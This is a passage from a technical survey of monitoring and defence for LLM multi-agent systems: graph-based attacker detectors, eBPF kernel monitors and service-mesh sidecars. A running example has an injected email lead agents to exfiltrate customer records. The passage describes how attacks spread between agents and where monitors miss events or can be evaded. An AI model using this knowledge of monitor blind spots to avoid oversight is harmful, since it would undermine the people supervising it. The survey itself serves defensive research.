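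Miao and colleagues compared the two detectors by AUC. Training on labelled attacks gave G-Safeguard a large advantage on attack types it had already seen. Its AUC on these was close to 100%, while BlindGuard's was mostly between 70% and 90%. But when they trained G-Safeguard on injected prompts and tested it on poisoned memories, its AUC dropped to between 59.56% and 64.00%, depending on the topology, while BlindGuard's was between 73.33% and 78.67%.

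BlindGuard also prunes. The paper describes removing a flagged agent's edges in both directions, although its formula removes only the outgoing ones.

*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) also needs no labels. Its graph has a separate node for each agent at each time step. A neural network compresses the graph and then reconstructs the text vectors and the edges. It reconstructs familiar patterns well, so a large reconstruction error suggests something unusual. GUARDIAN removes the most anomalous node before the discussion continues. The method targets fabricated facts as well as attacks, because both can spread from one agent to the next. A monitor that uses it would need another way to tell an honest mistake from an attack.

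### Attackers and the agents they infect

G-Safeguard and BlindGuard classify agents as normal or malicious. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third category for infected agents, which the attacker does not control directly but which have adopted the attacker's position. The paper defines an infected agent as one that gave a sound response at the start and a compromised one in a later round.

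They tested whether this distinction matters by letting attackers act for one round and then applying different defences. After three rounds, the attack success rate was higher when the defence dealt only with the attackers than when it also dealt with infected agents, because the infected agents kept the attack going by themselves. The reported difference was 11% for memory attacks and 30% for tool attacks.

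To find infected agents, INFA-Guard looks at each agent's latest text vector, its change since the previous round and its average over all rounds. It gives the agent one score for being an attacker and another for being infected. It also uses the fact that an infection has to come from somewhere. During training, the network pays a penalty for each agent of

P_inf × (1 − A)² × (1 − B)²

where P_inf is the agent's own infection score, A is the highest attacker score among its neighbours and B the highest infection score among them. If P_inf is 0.8 and both A and B are 0.1, the penalty is 0.52. With a likely attacker next door, so that A is 0.9, it falls to 0.006. The network therefore learns to avoid reporting isolated infections.

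This rule depends on the graph containing every channel. If the graph included only the example firm's messages, Deploy would look isolated and the rule would favour classifying it as harmless. To prevent this, the team would have to add the shared folder as an edge.

INFA-Guard replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent least likely to be an attacker, instead of pruning, and uses a language model to remove malicious content from the replies of infected agents. Copying works when eight similar agents debate the same question. But at the firm, replacing Inbox with a copy of Data would leave no agent to read the mail.

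### Repair and replay

PropGuard, from May 2026, tries to undo the damage. Yan and colleagues build a graph with one node for each agent in each round, and give every node two descriptions. The short one contains only the agent's response. The full one adds the messages it received, its memory and its tool results. PropGuard then works through five steps:

1. A graph neural network scores all the nodes from the short descriptions and picks the three most suspicious.
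2. A small language model, the inspector, starts at each of these and reads the full descriptions. It adds one neighbouring node at a time to a suspicious region and decides when to stop.
3. A larger model examines each node in the region. It decides whether the node is harmful and whether the cause was a message, a tool, a memory or the agent itself.
4. PropGuard treats a harmful node as a source if no other harmful node leads to it. It repairs the source, for example by cleaning the memory or generating the response again without the malicious instruction.
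5. It replays everything that depended on the source, in order, so that later agents redo their work with clean input.

The inspector learned this search through reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. The reward was higher for regions that matched the true path of a simulated attack, and it fell slightly for each node the inspector added.

The search can find attackers even when it starts from the wrong agents. In one memory attack, all three starting nodes belonged to honest agents that had been misled. Yan and colleagues report that the inspector still found every attacker and that the group's final answer became correct, although the inspector also flagged one honest agent, which PropGuard repaired unnecessarily.

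### PropGuard's results by topology and attack

The table gives the attack success rate in per cent after three rounds. The prompt attacks use CSQA questions, the tool attacks come from the InjecAgent collection, and the memory attacks follow the PoisonRAG method. All agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. Yan and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, using each method's official settings where available.

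| Topology and attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | INFA-Guard | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, prompts | 52.0 | 26.7 | 31.3 | 29.7 | 16.0 |
| Chain, tools | 44.0 | 26.7 | 24.3 | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| Chain, memory | 29.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 | 10.3 | 6.7 |
| Tree, prompts | 50.0 | 27.3 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 18.0 |
| Tree, tools | 48.3 | 20.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 | 8.0 |
| Tree, memory | 35.0 | 14.0 | 13.3 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
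| Star, prompts | 56.3 | 24.7 | 27.7 | 24.7 | 21.0 |
| Star, tools | 41.3 | 16.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 9.0 |
| Star, memory | 34.3 | 18.0 | 15.7 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Random, prompts | 44.7 | 27.3 | 31.0 | 28.7 | 18.3 |
| Random, tools | 48.3 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 |
| Random, memory | 45.7 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 12.3 | 7.7 |

PropGuard has the lowest rate in every row. Its lead over the best rival in the table is largest for tool attacks on a chain, at 13.7 percentage points, and smallest for memory attacks on a tree, at 1.6 points. The inspector was trained only on random topologies, so its results on the other three suggest that what it learned applies beyond a single layout.

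Reducing the number of compromised agents did not always improve the group's outcome. Yan and colleagues also report how often the majority of agents reached the right answer or resisted the attack. For prompt attacks on agents arranged in a chain, this figure was 75.0% with both G-Safeguard and PropGuard, even though PropGuard left far fewer agents compromised. The group-level figures are consistent with about 60 tasks per setting, so a difference of three or four points would amount to two tasks.

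The team also compared repair with pruning inside PropGuard, on the random topology, and found that repair mainly helped keep the group working. Pruning the sources instead of repairing them raised the attack success rate for tool attacks only from 7.3% to 10.3%, but lowered group-level success from 96.7% to 86.7%.

Defences that don't use the graph gave mixed results when agents were connected in a chain. AgentSafe, which controls who may send and read what, cut tool attacks to 10.0%, compared with 26.7% for G-Safeguard. But on a set of maths problems, all four non-graph defences in the main comparison did worse than no defence.

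### The example firm: pruning, repair and replay

Suppose the firm runs G-Safeguard and counts each handover as a round. Inbox gives Planner the malicious task at 9.02, and the detector flags Inbox a moment later. Pruning removes the edge from Inbox to Planner, but Planner already has the task and asks Data for the records at 9.03. The attack continues, and the pruning also stops the office's ordinary mail from reaching Planner.

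INFA-Guard's third category is useful here because a monitor that also classifies Planner as infected before 9.03 can correct the request to Data. After 9.04, when Data has written the file, correcting messages is no longer enough. Deploy will read the folder at 10.00 even if Data can no longer send anything, so someone has to remove or quarantine the file.

PropGuard could in principle trace the file back to Inbox, remove the instruction, and replay the work of Planner and Data. This would work only if its graph included the folder and the replay replaced the old file. It would have almost an hour to do so before the customer records leave the firm at 10.00, after which no replay can bring them back. Repeating a step does little harm when agents are only answering questions, but an agent that sends mail or changes a cloud account would need a way to reverse its actions, or at least a rule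 against performing them twice.

The detectors also might not notice Inbox at all. In a debate, every agent answers the same question, and the attacker's text stands out because it argues for something else. The firm's agents do different jobs, so their text normally differs. A detector that looks for unusual text might flag Deploy instead, because its text has the least in common with the others'. Wang and colleagues tested G-Safeguard on agents with different roles, using a framework called CAMEL, and it identified attackers with more than 80% accuracy. But those agents were still answering questions from CSQA and a similar test.

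### How well the results hold up in other hands

Three later teams have rerun G-Safeguard to compare it with their own methods. The table shows the attack success rate without a defence and with G-Safeguard. All four sets of results come from GPT-4o-mini agents in random topologies after three rounds.

| Who ran the test | Prompts (CSQA) | Tools | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, its developers | 54.2 → 29.4 | 26.2 → 3.3 | 14.6 → 11.1 |
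| Miao and colleagues (BlindGuard) | 42.0 → 19.0 | 39.8 → 5.1 | 24.7 → 7.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues (INFA-Guard) | 59.3 → 31.7 | 67.5 → 13.1 | 38.3 → 18.0 |
| Yan and colleagues (PropGuard) | 44.7 → 27.3 | 48.3 → 25.3 | 45.7 → 18.3 |

G-Safeguard reduced the rate in every case, which is good evidence that it helps in this kind of test. The size of the effect is much less certain. Without a defence, tool attacks compromised 26.2% of agents in one study and 67.5% in another, although the set-ups were nominally similar. Comparing rates between papers is therefore not very informative.

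Methods also tend to perform better in their developers' own tests. INFA-Guard reduced the success rate of tool attacks to 2.1% in its own paper but only to 17.7% in PropGuard's, even though the rate without a defense was lower there. No paper on a competing method has yet tested PropGuard.

Each team behind these reruns had its own method to promote, so the reruns are not independent replications. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also reports results for G-Safeguard and BlindGuard close to the earlier ones, but it shares several authors with BlindGuard. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) adapts both detectors to a recommendation system whose agents represent users and items, and finds that BlindGuard moderately reduces contamination among the user agents in most settings. The researchers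 rebuilt part of BlindGuard to fit the new graph, so this tests the idea more than the original software.

*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable results for graph-based detectors. It compares them with the team's own method, AcMAS, which reads the numerical states inside each agent's model and needs no graph. When agents worked in fixed rounds, the graph-based detectors reached an F1 score of 0.72 and AcMAS reached 0.94. When agents worked whenever they had a task, the scores were 0.38 and 0.93. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to delayed and irregular messages, which produce graphs unlike those the detectors trained on. They had an interest in this result too, since they were testing their own method. A firm that rents its models from a provider also usually cannot use AcMAS, because it cannot read the models' internal states. But the criticism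 of graph-based detectors applies to the example firm, where Deploy runs on the hour and the other agents run when mail arrives.

### What the tests assume

The main results for PropGuard and INFA-Guard come from three-round conversations, and PropGuard's published examples involve eight agents. G-Safeguard was tested with 20 to 80 agents, and BlindGuard and INFA-Guard with 20 and 50, but these larger groups still held short, simulated discussions. Miao and colleagues list the lack of tests outside simulation as a limitation of BlindGuard.

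All of these detectors also assume that the monitor knows who can send messages to whom and can read every message. The example firm's default traces leave out the text of the task that Inbox gives Planner. Without that text, a graph neural network has very little to analyze at the point where the attack begins to spread.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) studies detection under conditions closer to real use. Its detector uses the content of tool calls and needs no access to the model's internals. The researchers tested it on real traffic from agents that use MCP, and no task appeared in both the training and test data. This guards against a detector that only learns to recognise particular tasks.

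### Harmless runs and the cost to useful work

The main comparisons measure attacked runs, so the published success rates do not show how often the detectors would interrupt harmless runs, on which a firm's agents spend nearly all their time.

Every run in BlindGuard's test contained exactly three compromised agents, and the detector always flagged the three agents with the highest scores. The test therefore didn't show whether the detector could tell if an attack was taking place. On a run with no attack, it would disconnect three uncompromised agents. A firm would need to flag agents whose scores exceed a threshold, rather than a fixed number of agents. Because attacks are rare in practice, even a low false positive rate would then make most alerts false.

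A false alarm does more harm here than in a system that only notifies an analyst, because the response is automatic. Xu and colleagues found that systems completed 83% of tasks with methods that isolate suspected agents, compared with 97% with AcMAS, which tries to correct an agent's internal state and leave it running. Zhou and colleagues report that INFA-Guard, which replaces attackers and cleans replies, increased the text the models read by only 7.2% and the text they wrote by 9.3%. PropGuard takes longer than the simpler graph-based methods because it has to explore, diagnose and replay.

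Newer work has begun to measure directly how defences perform on harmless runs. *The Price of Safety* (2026) tests four defences against poisoned memory on ordinary conversations. It finds that answer accuracy alone misses how often a defence withholds memories from the agent, and that most of a previously reported penalty came from a change of model between the defended and undefended runs. *MAS-Guard* (2026) reports task success on harmless cases alongside the attack success rate. It also uses more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.3, whereas the main results for G-Safeguard's successors rest largely on GPT-4o-mini. The choice of model matters because a newer one may resist some of these attacks and be vulnerable to others.

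### Attackers who know about the detector

The main experiments on G-Safeguard, BlindGuard, INFA-Guard and PropGuard use attacks from fixed collections of prompts, tool outputs and false memories, which do not change in response to the defence. A real attacker could learn roughly how a detector works and adjust the malicious text until the detector scores it lower. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) treats such evasion as unavoidable in network intrusion and malware detection, and calls robustness against it a defining requirement.

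The closest measurement comes from Xu and colleagues, who tested graph-based detectors on stealthy attacks, in which the text looks harmless but misleads the agent's reasoning. The detectors reached an F1 score of 0.74 when the agents took turns and 0.46 when they did not. Xu and colleagues do not describe the attacks as tuned against a particular detector, so an attacker who tuned them might evade detection more often.

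An attacker could also control and coordinate several agents. *GroupGuard* (2026) argues that most earlier work studies malicious agents individually and overlooks organised groups. Miao and colleagues designed BlindGuard's group-wide average partly to detect collusion, because colluding agents can look normal to their neighbours but still differ from the group as a whole. That comparison becomes less useful as the colluding agents approach a majority.

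## Monitoring agents from the operating system kernel

The graphs described so far depend largely on what agent software reports about itself, so they can miss what a script does after an agent starts it. But to open a file, the script has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the disk, the network and every running program. A monitor in the kernel can therefore record what the script did, even if the agent's framework didn't report it.

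### System calls, eBPF and provenance graphs

A system call is a request from a program to the kernel. On Linux, `openat` opens a file, `execve` runs a program and `connect` opens a network connection. To send the customer records out of the firm, Deploy's process has to open the file and connect to the outside address, regardless of the reasons in its model's output.

eBPF is a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel when such events occur. As *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) explains, a developer compiles the program into bytecode, a compact intermediate form, and submits it to the kernel. There a component called the verifier checks it. The verifier rejects a program if it cannot establish that the program will finish and will use memory correctly. *Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments* (2026) gives the usual size limit as one million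 instructions. The programs keep their results in maps, which are tables that software outside the kernel can also read.

A developer can attach an eBPF program to a fixed point that the kernel provides (a tracepoint), to a function inside the kernel (a kprobe), or to a function in an ordinary program or library (a uprobe). Uprobes are particularly useful for monitoring agents because they can capture an agent's exchanges with its model.

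Several general security tools use eBPF:

- Falco compares system calls with a set of rules and raises an alert when one matches.
- Tetragon records the start and end of every process by default, including the program, its arguments, its user and its parent process, according to Tetragon's *Process lifecycle*. To record other kernel activity, an administrator has to write a policy, as Tetragon's *Use Cases* explains.
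- Tracee collects 330 system calls and some other events, according to Aqua Security's *Aqua Tracee*. It also flags suspicious patterns, such as a program that runs without a file on disk.

Tetragon also records which Kubernetes pod a process belongs to. In the four-agent firm, where Data and Deploy share a service account, this would show which of the two agents had used it to open a connection.

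Investigators can join such records into a provenance graph, whose nodes are processes, files and network connections and whose edges record which affected which, and when. Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026), in *Rising From the Ashes*, describe two ways to search it: backwards from an alert to find the cause, or forwards to find what else the attacker affected. DARPA funded a programme, Transparent Computing, to make this possible in real time. In the example, the graph would contain the route

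Data's process → file → Deploy's process → outside address

This includes the link from Data to Deploy that a graph of messages lacks, but the link is hard to find among so many records. Ciocarlie and colleagues, citing research from 2019, report that even organisations of modest size generate up to hundreds of millions of records a day and tens of thousands of alerts a week.

### Seeing an action without its reason

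A kernel record shows an action but not why the agent took it. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the semantic gap. In the paper's example, an agent is asked to tidy up a program's code. While looking up documentation, it reads a malicious web page and inserts a back door. The framework's log shows that the agent ran a script successfully, and the kernel's log shows that a shell wrote to a file. Neither log shows that the web page changed the agent's task.

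The gap matters less for Deploy's connection to the outside address than for Data's malicious write to the shared folder. Deploy normally connects only to the firm's cloud provider, so a simple rule about destinations would catch the connection. A rule about files would be much less useful for Data, which writes to the shared folder as part of its job. The malicious write uses the same system calls as a harmless one, from the same process and on the same folder.

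The Falco project has begun to look for this missing context in the agent itself. Grasso's *Introducing Prempti* presents an experimental tool that applies Falco's rules to coding agents. It can either keep a log or block actions that break a rule. According to Sysdig's *Prempti*, however, the tool intercepts actions at the agent's hooks rather than at system calls. Hooks are points where the agent's software lets other code inspect what it is about to do. The tool can therefore check the command that an agent is about to run, but not everything the command does afterwards.

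### How AgentSight links model traffic to actions

AgentSight, which Zheng and colleagues published in August 2025, records both the agent's exchanges with its model and the resulting system calls. It then joins them in four steps:

1. **Read the model traffic.** An agent usually reaches its model over an encrypted connection. Its program passes each prompt to an encryption library such as OpenSSL through a function called `SSL_write`, and collects each reply through `SSL_read`. AgentSight attaches uprobes to both functions, so it copies the prompt before encryption and the reply after decryption. The agent's own code stays as it is.
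2. **Follow child processes.** If the agent starts a shell and the shell starts a compiler, AgentSight adds both to a tree with the agent at the root. A filter in the kernel discards events from processes outside the tree.
3. **Link actions to replies.** AgentSight uses three signals: whether the acting process descends from the agent, whether the action came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model's reply, and whether the two share details such as a file name, web address or command.
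4. **Interpret the result.** A second language model reads the combined record in the role of a security analyst, then returns an explanation and a confidence score.

Suppose Deploy's model replies with a command to send `customers.csv` to an outside address. A fifth of a second later, a child process of Deploy opens that file and connects to that address, so all three signals link the action to the reply. If the process waited a minute before connecting, the timing would no longer link them, but the ancestry and the address still would.

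Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed Claude Code, a coding agent, on three tasks. They ran each task three times with the monitor and three times without it. Their claim of less than 3% overhead refers to the average, which was 2.9%. The highest overhead was 4.9%, or 1.1 seconds, for writing code. Three runs are few for this kind of test because the time a model takes to reply varies.

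The AgentSight paper also reports three case studies. In one, a development agent was asked to download and build a program. The program's instructions sent the agent to a web page containing a hidden prompt, which made it read a system file listing user accounts and send the file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the trace a high attack score because the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal.

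In another case, unrelated to security, a research agent kept calling a search tool with the wrong arguments and got the same error each time. AgentSight detected the unusual resource use, and the second model identified the loop.

In the remaining case, six coding agents worked on the same project and produced 3,153 events after merging. AgentSight showed that the user interface and testing agents sometimes blocked each other because both needed the same files. Zheng and colleagues concluded that clearer roles could save time and money. The case shows that a kernel monitor can record how agents interfere with one another through files, but none of the six was under attack, so it provides little evidence about detecting lateral movement. Zheng and colleagues do not report a detection rate or a false positive rate for any of the cases.

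### AgentLoupe and labels on files

AgentSight has difficulty with actions that happen long after the agent has finished. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a compromised agent that installs a scheduled job on a Linux machine. An hour later, the system's scheduler runs the job. The scheduler is not a descendant of the agent, so AgentSight's filter discards its events, and an hour is far outside the time window. Deploy's hourly run creates much the same problem in the example firm, since it does not descend from Data either.

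AgentLoupe gives each interaction with a model a numbered label and attaches the label to whatever the agent touches. The label passes on in these situations:

| Event | What happens to the label |
|---|---|
| A process starts a child | The child takes its parent's label |
| A process writes to a file | The file takes the process's label |
| A process opens or runs a file | The process takes the file's label |
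| A process sends data through a socket, one end of a connection | The socket takes the process's label, and the process that receives the data takes it from there |

Without limits, labels would soon spread to most of the machine. AgentLoupe therefore creates a new label for each independent prompt, with a pointer to the old one. It also blocks transfers that would replace a newer label with an older one or carry a label into a different session, but it records them so that an investigator can still follow the connection.

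Suppose Data and Deploy run on the same machine and the shared folder is on its disk. Data's work for Planner has label 12, which passes to the file at 9.04. Deploy opens the file at 10.00 and takes label 12. When Deploy sends the file's contents to its model, it gets label 13, which points to 12. Its connection to the outside address has label 13, so an investigator can follow the pointer to Data's exchange with its model an hour earlier. If Deploy had received label 13 before opening the file, AgentLoupe would have kept label 13 and recorded the link to 12.

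Each label takes some work to maintain. Bao and colleagues measured AgentLoupe and AgentSight on the same machine, again with Claude Code, over five runs of each task. The table also includes Zheng and colleagues' figures for similar but not identical tasks.

| Task | AgentSight, developers' test | AgentSight, Bao's test | AgentLoupe without passing labels on | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
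| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

The negative figure roughly indicates the size of the random variation, since a monitor cannot make a program faster. AgentSight's average overhead was 2.9% in both tests, although its results for individual tasks differed. Compiling involves many system calls and few exchanges with the model, and most of AgentLoupe's overhead on that task comes from passing labels on.

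Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two staged attacks. The first was a version of the scheduled job, which opened a remote-control connection. AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries, and the labels linked the scheduler's actions to the model interaction in which the agent had written the script. In the second attack, an agent wrote a malicious instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions that coding agents read when they start. In a later session, an agent read the file and ran the attacker's command in response to an ordinary request. The label on the file connected the two sessions. A language model that analysed the records rated both attacks 5, the highest threat level in the paper, with a confidence of 0.95 for the first and 0.90 for the second.

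The second attack resembles the example firm's more closely, because one agent session redirects another through a file and the two never exchange a message. Bao and colleagues say that AgentSight could not have traced either attack. This follows from its design, but they did not run it on the attacks and list such a comparison as future work. They acknowledge that the false positive and false negative rates of the labelling "remain unquantified", so an investigator has no estimate of how often a label connects unrelated events or fails to connect related ones.

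Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, describe a simpler version that marks processes and files but does not read model traffic. A marker shows that a process or file has a connection to a monitored agent. Let τ be a row of zeros and ones, one for each process and file, and let C be a table with a single 1 that shows which of them the latest event connected. The marker spreads by

τ ← τ ∨ (τ ⊗ C)

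where ⊗ multiplies the row by the table using "and" and "or" in place of multiplication and addition, and ∨ means "or". If the monitor starts with Data alone, and the entries stand for Data, the file and Deploy, τ begins as (1, 0, 0). Data's write changes it to (1, 1, 0), and Deploy's read to (1, 1, 1). If the firm monitored all four agents, Deploy would start with a 1 and the read would change nothing. The investigator would then need the list of individual events, which Agent-Warden also keeps.

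Agent-Warden reconstructed the expected chain in all 30 runs with each of its two storage methods, on each of two kinds of processor. Every run used the same prepared sequence of events, in which an independent program read a file written by the agent's script. The runs therefore show that the mechanism is repeatable, but provide little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar activity. Agent-Warden added 0.2–3.5% overhead on an artificial workload of process and file operations.

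### AScope's paths through agents and processes

*Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes AScope, which combines the agents' own logs with kernel records instead of intercepting encrypted traffic. AScope lines up the two sets of records by time and gives each agent, process and file a consistent name. It then builds a graph with edges from one agent to another, from agents to the processes they start, and from processes to other processes, files and network addresses.

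The researchers' opening example resembles the attack on the four-agent firm. A hidden instruction in an outside email makes a planning agent obtain employees' addresses through a data agent, then have a third agent send those employees phishing messages.

To decide which paths to examine, AScope first uses a language model to find sensitive items, such as passwords, personal details and system files, in messages and tool calls. It then gives each event e a risk score:

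w(e) = S × a × (1 + b·u)

S is the combined sensitivity of the items in the event, and a is a weight for the type of operation. The value of u is 1 if the event involves an untrusted destination and 0 otherwise, and b sets how much that matters. A path of events e₁ to eₘ, at times t₁ to tₘ, scores

Σ γ^(tₘ − tᵢ) × w(eᵢ)

where γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. The lower γ is, the less earlier events count.

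Suppose the database query and the file write score 10 each, the transfer to the outside address scores 20, and γ is 0.95 per minute. If Deploy sent the file at 9.05, the path would score 38.5. At 10.00 it scores 21.1, because the query and the write now add about half a point each. A low γ therefore gives fast attacks higher scores than slow ones, while a γ of 1 scores them the same.

The highest-scoring paths go to a supervisor, another language model, which checks whether the actions fit the task the user approved, whether sensitive information reached an untrusted destination, and whether a party with fewer privileges gained control of one with more. The last check addresses the confused deputy problem. It requires judgement because Planner has fewer permissions than Data, so every ordinary request from Planner to Data fits the paper's formula.

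Cai and colleagues tested AScope on ten attack scenarios that they built themselves, and marked the malicious nodes and paths by hand.

| | Marked | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 72 | 55 | 17 | 2 | 96.5% | 76.4% | 85.3% |
| Paths | 23 | 13 | 10 | 3 | 81.3% | 56.5% | 66.7% |

The result for paths is more relevant to lateral movement, because an investigator needs to know how the attacker got from one agent to the next. AScope missed 10 of the 23 paths, partly because it merges paths that meet at the same node. It still found most of the nodes, which may be enough for an investigator to reconstruct a missing path by hand.

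The same supervisor did much worse with the raw logs than with the graph, and its F1 score for nodes was 21.9%. G-Safeguard scored 9.5%, although its developers did not design it to find malicious processes and files.

All ten scenarios contained an attack, so they do not measure how often AScope would interrupt harmless work. A second experiment used 645 traces from AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection. AgentDojo has no kernel records, so AScope had only the agents' logs. AScope and a rival detector, AlignmentCheck, each caught 284 of the 288 traces in which the attack succeeded. AScope also flagged 22.7% of the other 357, compared with 9.8% for AlignmentCheck. Those traces contained attacks that failed, so a security team might want to see some of those alarms, and the flag rates do not measure how often either detector would interrupt harmless work.

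AScope took between 52 and 197 seconds to analyse a scenario of about 2,000 log entries, depending on the language model. In the example firm, that would be fast enough to find the file well before Deploy's run at 10.00, but too slow to stop the transfer once it had begun. The experiments with kernel records ran on Windows 11, so they test joining the two kinds of record, but not eBPF on Linux.

### What a kernel monitor can miss

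Kernel-level monitoring can miss system actions, contrary to Zheng and colleagues' claim that it ensures "no system action from process creation to file I/O goes unobserved". Kernel probes have blind spots, and an attacker with kernel privileges can undermine them. A monitor can also miss a great deal when nothing is trying to evade it. For example, the scheduled job in AgentLoupe's test used ordinary system calls, but AgentSight would have discarded them.

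Reading the model traffic requires attaching the uprobe to the encryption function that the agent uses. Bao and colleagues say that AgentLoupe needs the correct attachment point for each agent framework. AgentLoupe also copies at most about 128 KiB of each encrypted record, roughly 130,000 characters of plain English, and marks anything longer as incomplete. An investigator can then see that text is missing but cannot read it. Complete copies cause a privacy problem because they include the mail in Inbox's prompts, even if the firm has kept that mail out of its traces.

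Falco can lose events on busy machines because it passes them from the kernel to its analysis program through fixed-size buffers, and drops some when a buffer is full. Its documentation for version 0.41 suggests treating a loss of 1–2% on a company's busiest servers as acceptable. The documentation's sample log comes from a machine with 96 processors that handled about 93,000 events a second without loss. A 1% loss at that rate would be about 930 events a second.

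Losing even a small share of events can leave a gap in a long chain of events. If a monitor needs five events to connect the email with the transfer and loses 2% of events at random, it has about a 90% chance of keeping all five. Real losses are likely to come in bursts, when the machine is busiest. They can also affect later detection. Falco's *Actions For Dropped System Call Events* warns that lost events can distort the tool's record of which processes and files are in use, and so affect the rules that rely on it.

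Labels can also fail by connecting too much. Suppose a nightly backup program reads Data's file and then writes 10,000 others. Under Agent-Warden's rules, the program picks up the first file's marker and passes it to every file it writes afterwards, even though most of them have nothing to do with Data. Agent-Warden also passes a marker from a finished child process to its parent, whether or not the parent used the child's output. Cui and colleagues chose this rule to avoid losing track of short-lived processes, and acknowledge that it can produce false positives. AgentLoupe creates a new label for each prompt, which should limit the spread, but Bao and colleagues have not measured how well this works.

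Agents that share a process are hard to tell apart at the kernel level, because the kernel treats them as one process. Inbox hands the task to Planner through their shared memory, without a system call. A monitor at the encryption library has an advantage here, because Planner must send the task to its model before acting on it. The table shows the published designs applied to the attack, assuming that all four agents run on one machine, that the shared folder is on its disk and that the monitor can read the model traffic.

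| Step | General kernel tool | AgentSight | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inbox reads the email | Connection to the mail server | Also the email, when Inbox sends it to its model | Same as AgentSight, with a label |
| 2. Inbox gives Planner a task | Nothing | The task, when Planner sends it to its model | Same as AgentSight, with a new label |
| 3. Planner asks Data for records | Connections to Data and the database | Also both agents' exchanges with their models | Also a link between the two agents' labels |
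| 4. Data writes the file | The write | The write and the model's reply behind it | Also a label on the file |
| 5. Deploy reads the file and sends it out | The read and the outside connection | Both, and the model's reply behind them, but no link to Data | Also a link to Data |

In step 2, an investigator could connect Inbox with Planner by comparing the text of their prompts. Connecting a system call with the right agent is harder. If the models behind Inbox and Planner both reply within a fifth of a second and the process then opens a file, the ancestry and timing fit either agent. AgentSight can then use only the file's name to choose between them, and both replies might mention it. Agent-Warden does not distinguish them, because all the threads in a process share one marker. AgentLoupe gives a new label to the thread that sent the prompt, which would help if the two agents used separate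 threads, but Bao and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

Assuming a single machine also favors these tools. AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden keep their labels in the memory of one machine's kernel, and neither paper describes a way to send them to another machine. The example firm keeps its shared folder on a file server. If Data and Deploy ran on different machines, the label on the file would stay on Data's machine, and Deploy would read the file without it. The firm would have to collect records from both machines and the file server, then match them by file name, contents and time. A restart also erases Agent-Warden's markers, so a file written before the restart would have no marker if Deploy read it afterwards.

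An agent that another company hosts runs on a kernel the firm does not control. If the firm replaced Data with such a service, its own monitor could record Planner's request and the reply, provided it could read the encrypted traffic. It could not record the database query, the files the service wrote or any calls the service made to other agents. The monitor also cannot record Deploy's changes to the firm's cloud account, because they take place on the cloud provider's machines. In both cases, the firm depends on the provider's logs and on what it can observe in its traffic with the provider.

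## Monitoring agents from sidecars and gateways

A kernel monitor covers one machine, but agents do much of their work by calling services on other machines. A network proxy in the path of those calls can log the source and destination of each call and block calls that break a rule. Companies already use proxies this way for ordinary software. A sidecar is a proxy that runs beside one workload and carries its network traffic. A gateway is a shared proxy through which agents reach tools, models or other agents.

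### One request through a sidecar

Istio is an open-source service mesh, which is a set of proxies for a company's workloads and the software that configures the proxies. Istio's sidecar proxy is Envoy, a separate open-source project. Suppose the four-agent firm uses Istio on Kubernetes, which groups containers into pods. Containers in the same pod share a network address. Inbox and Planner share a pod, Data and Deploy each have their own, and every pod has a sidecar.

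At 9.03 Planner asks Data for customer records. The request takes this route:

1. Planner's software sends the request to Data's address without encrypting it.
2. Forwarding rules in the pod's network settings redirect the request to Planner's sidecar. As NCC Group, a security consultancy, explains, a separate setup container can install these rules, so nobody has to change the agent's code.
3. Planner's sidecar connects to Data's sidecar with mutual TLS, a form of encryption in which both ends present a certificate. Each sidecar checks the other's.
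4. Data's sidecar checks the request against the firm's access rules and passes it to Data.

Each certificate contains a SPIFFE name based on the pod's service account. To get a certificate, the sidecar sends Istio's certificate authority a token that Kubernetes issued to the pod. According to Istio's *Security Model*, the authority issues certificates only for identities that the requester has proved. The log can therefore record the caller's service account, which is more useful than an IP address that may later belong to a different pod.

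By default, however, Istio also accepts connections without mutual TLS, so a caller with no certificate can reach Data without leaving a verified identity in the log, unless the firm switches to strict enforcement.

Envoy's *gRPC access logs (proto)* lists the fields that its logs have in common, including both addresses, the TLS details, the times and the number of bytes. For HTTP, a log can also include the method, path and response code. The entry at Data's sidecar might contain the following:

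| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Caller | Address of the pod that Inbox and Planner share, and the name in its certificate |
| Callee | Data's address and service name |
| Time | Started at 9.03, took 4.1 seconds |
| Size | 1,240 bytes received, 310 bytes sent |
| HTTP details | POST to `/tasks`, response code 200 |

The sidecar decrypts the request, so it could read the text of the task, but this entry contains only its size.

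Data's sidecar also logs Data's connection to the database a moment later, but it can't link that connection to the incoming request that caused it unless Data's software copies an identifier from the incoming request into the outgoing one. Without that identifier, if Data were handling ten requests at once, any of them could be the cause.

### Connections and content

A proxy that parses application messages, such as HTTP requests (Layer 7), can apply finer rules than one that uses only connections, addresses and ports (Layer 4).

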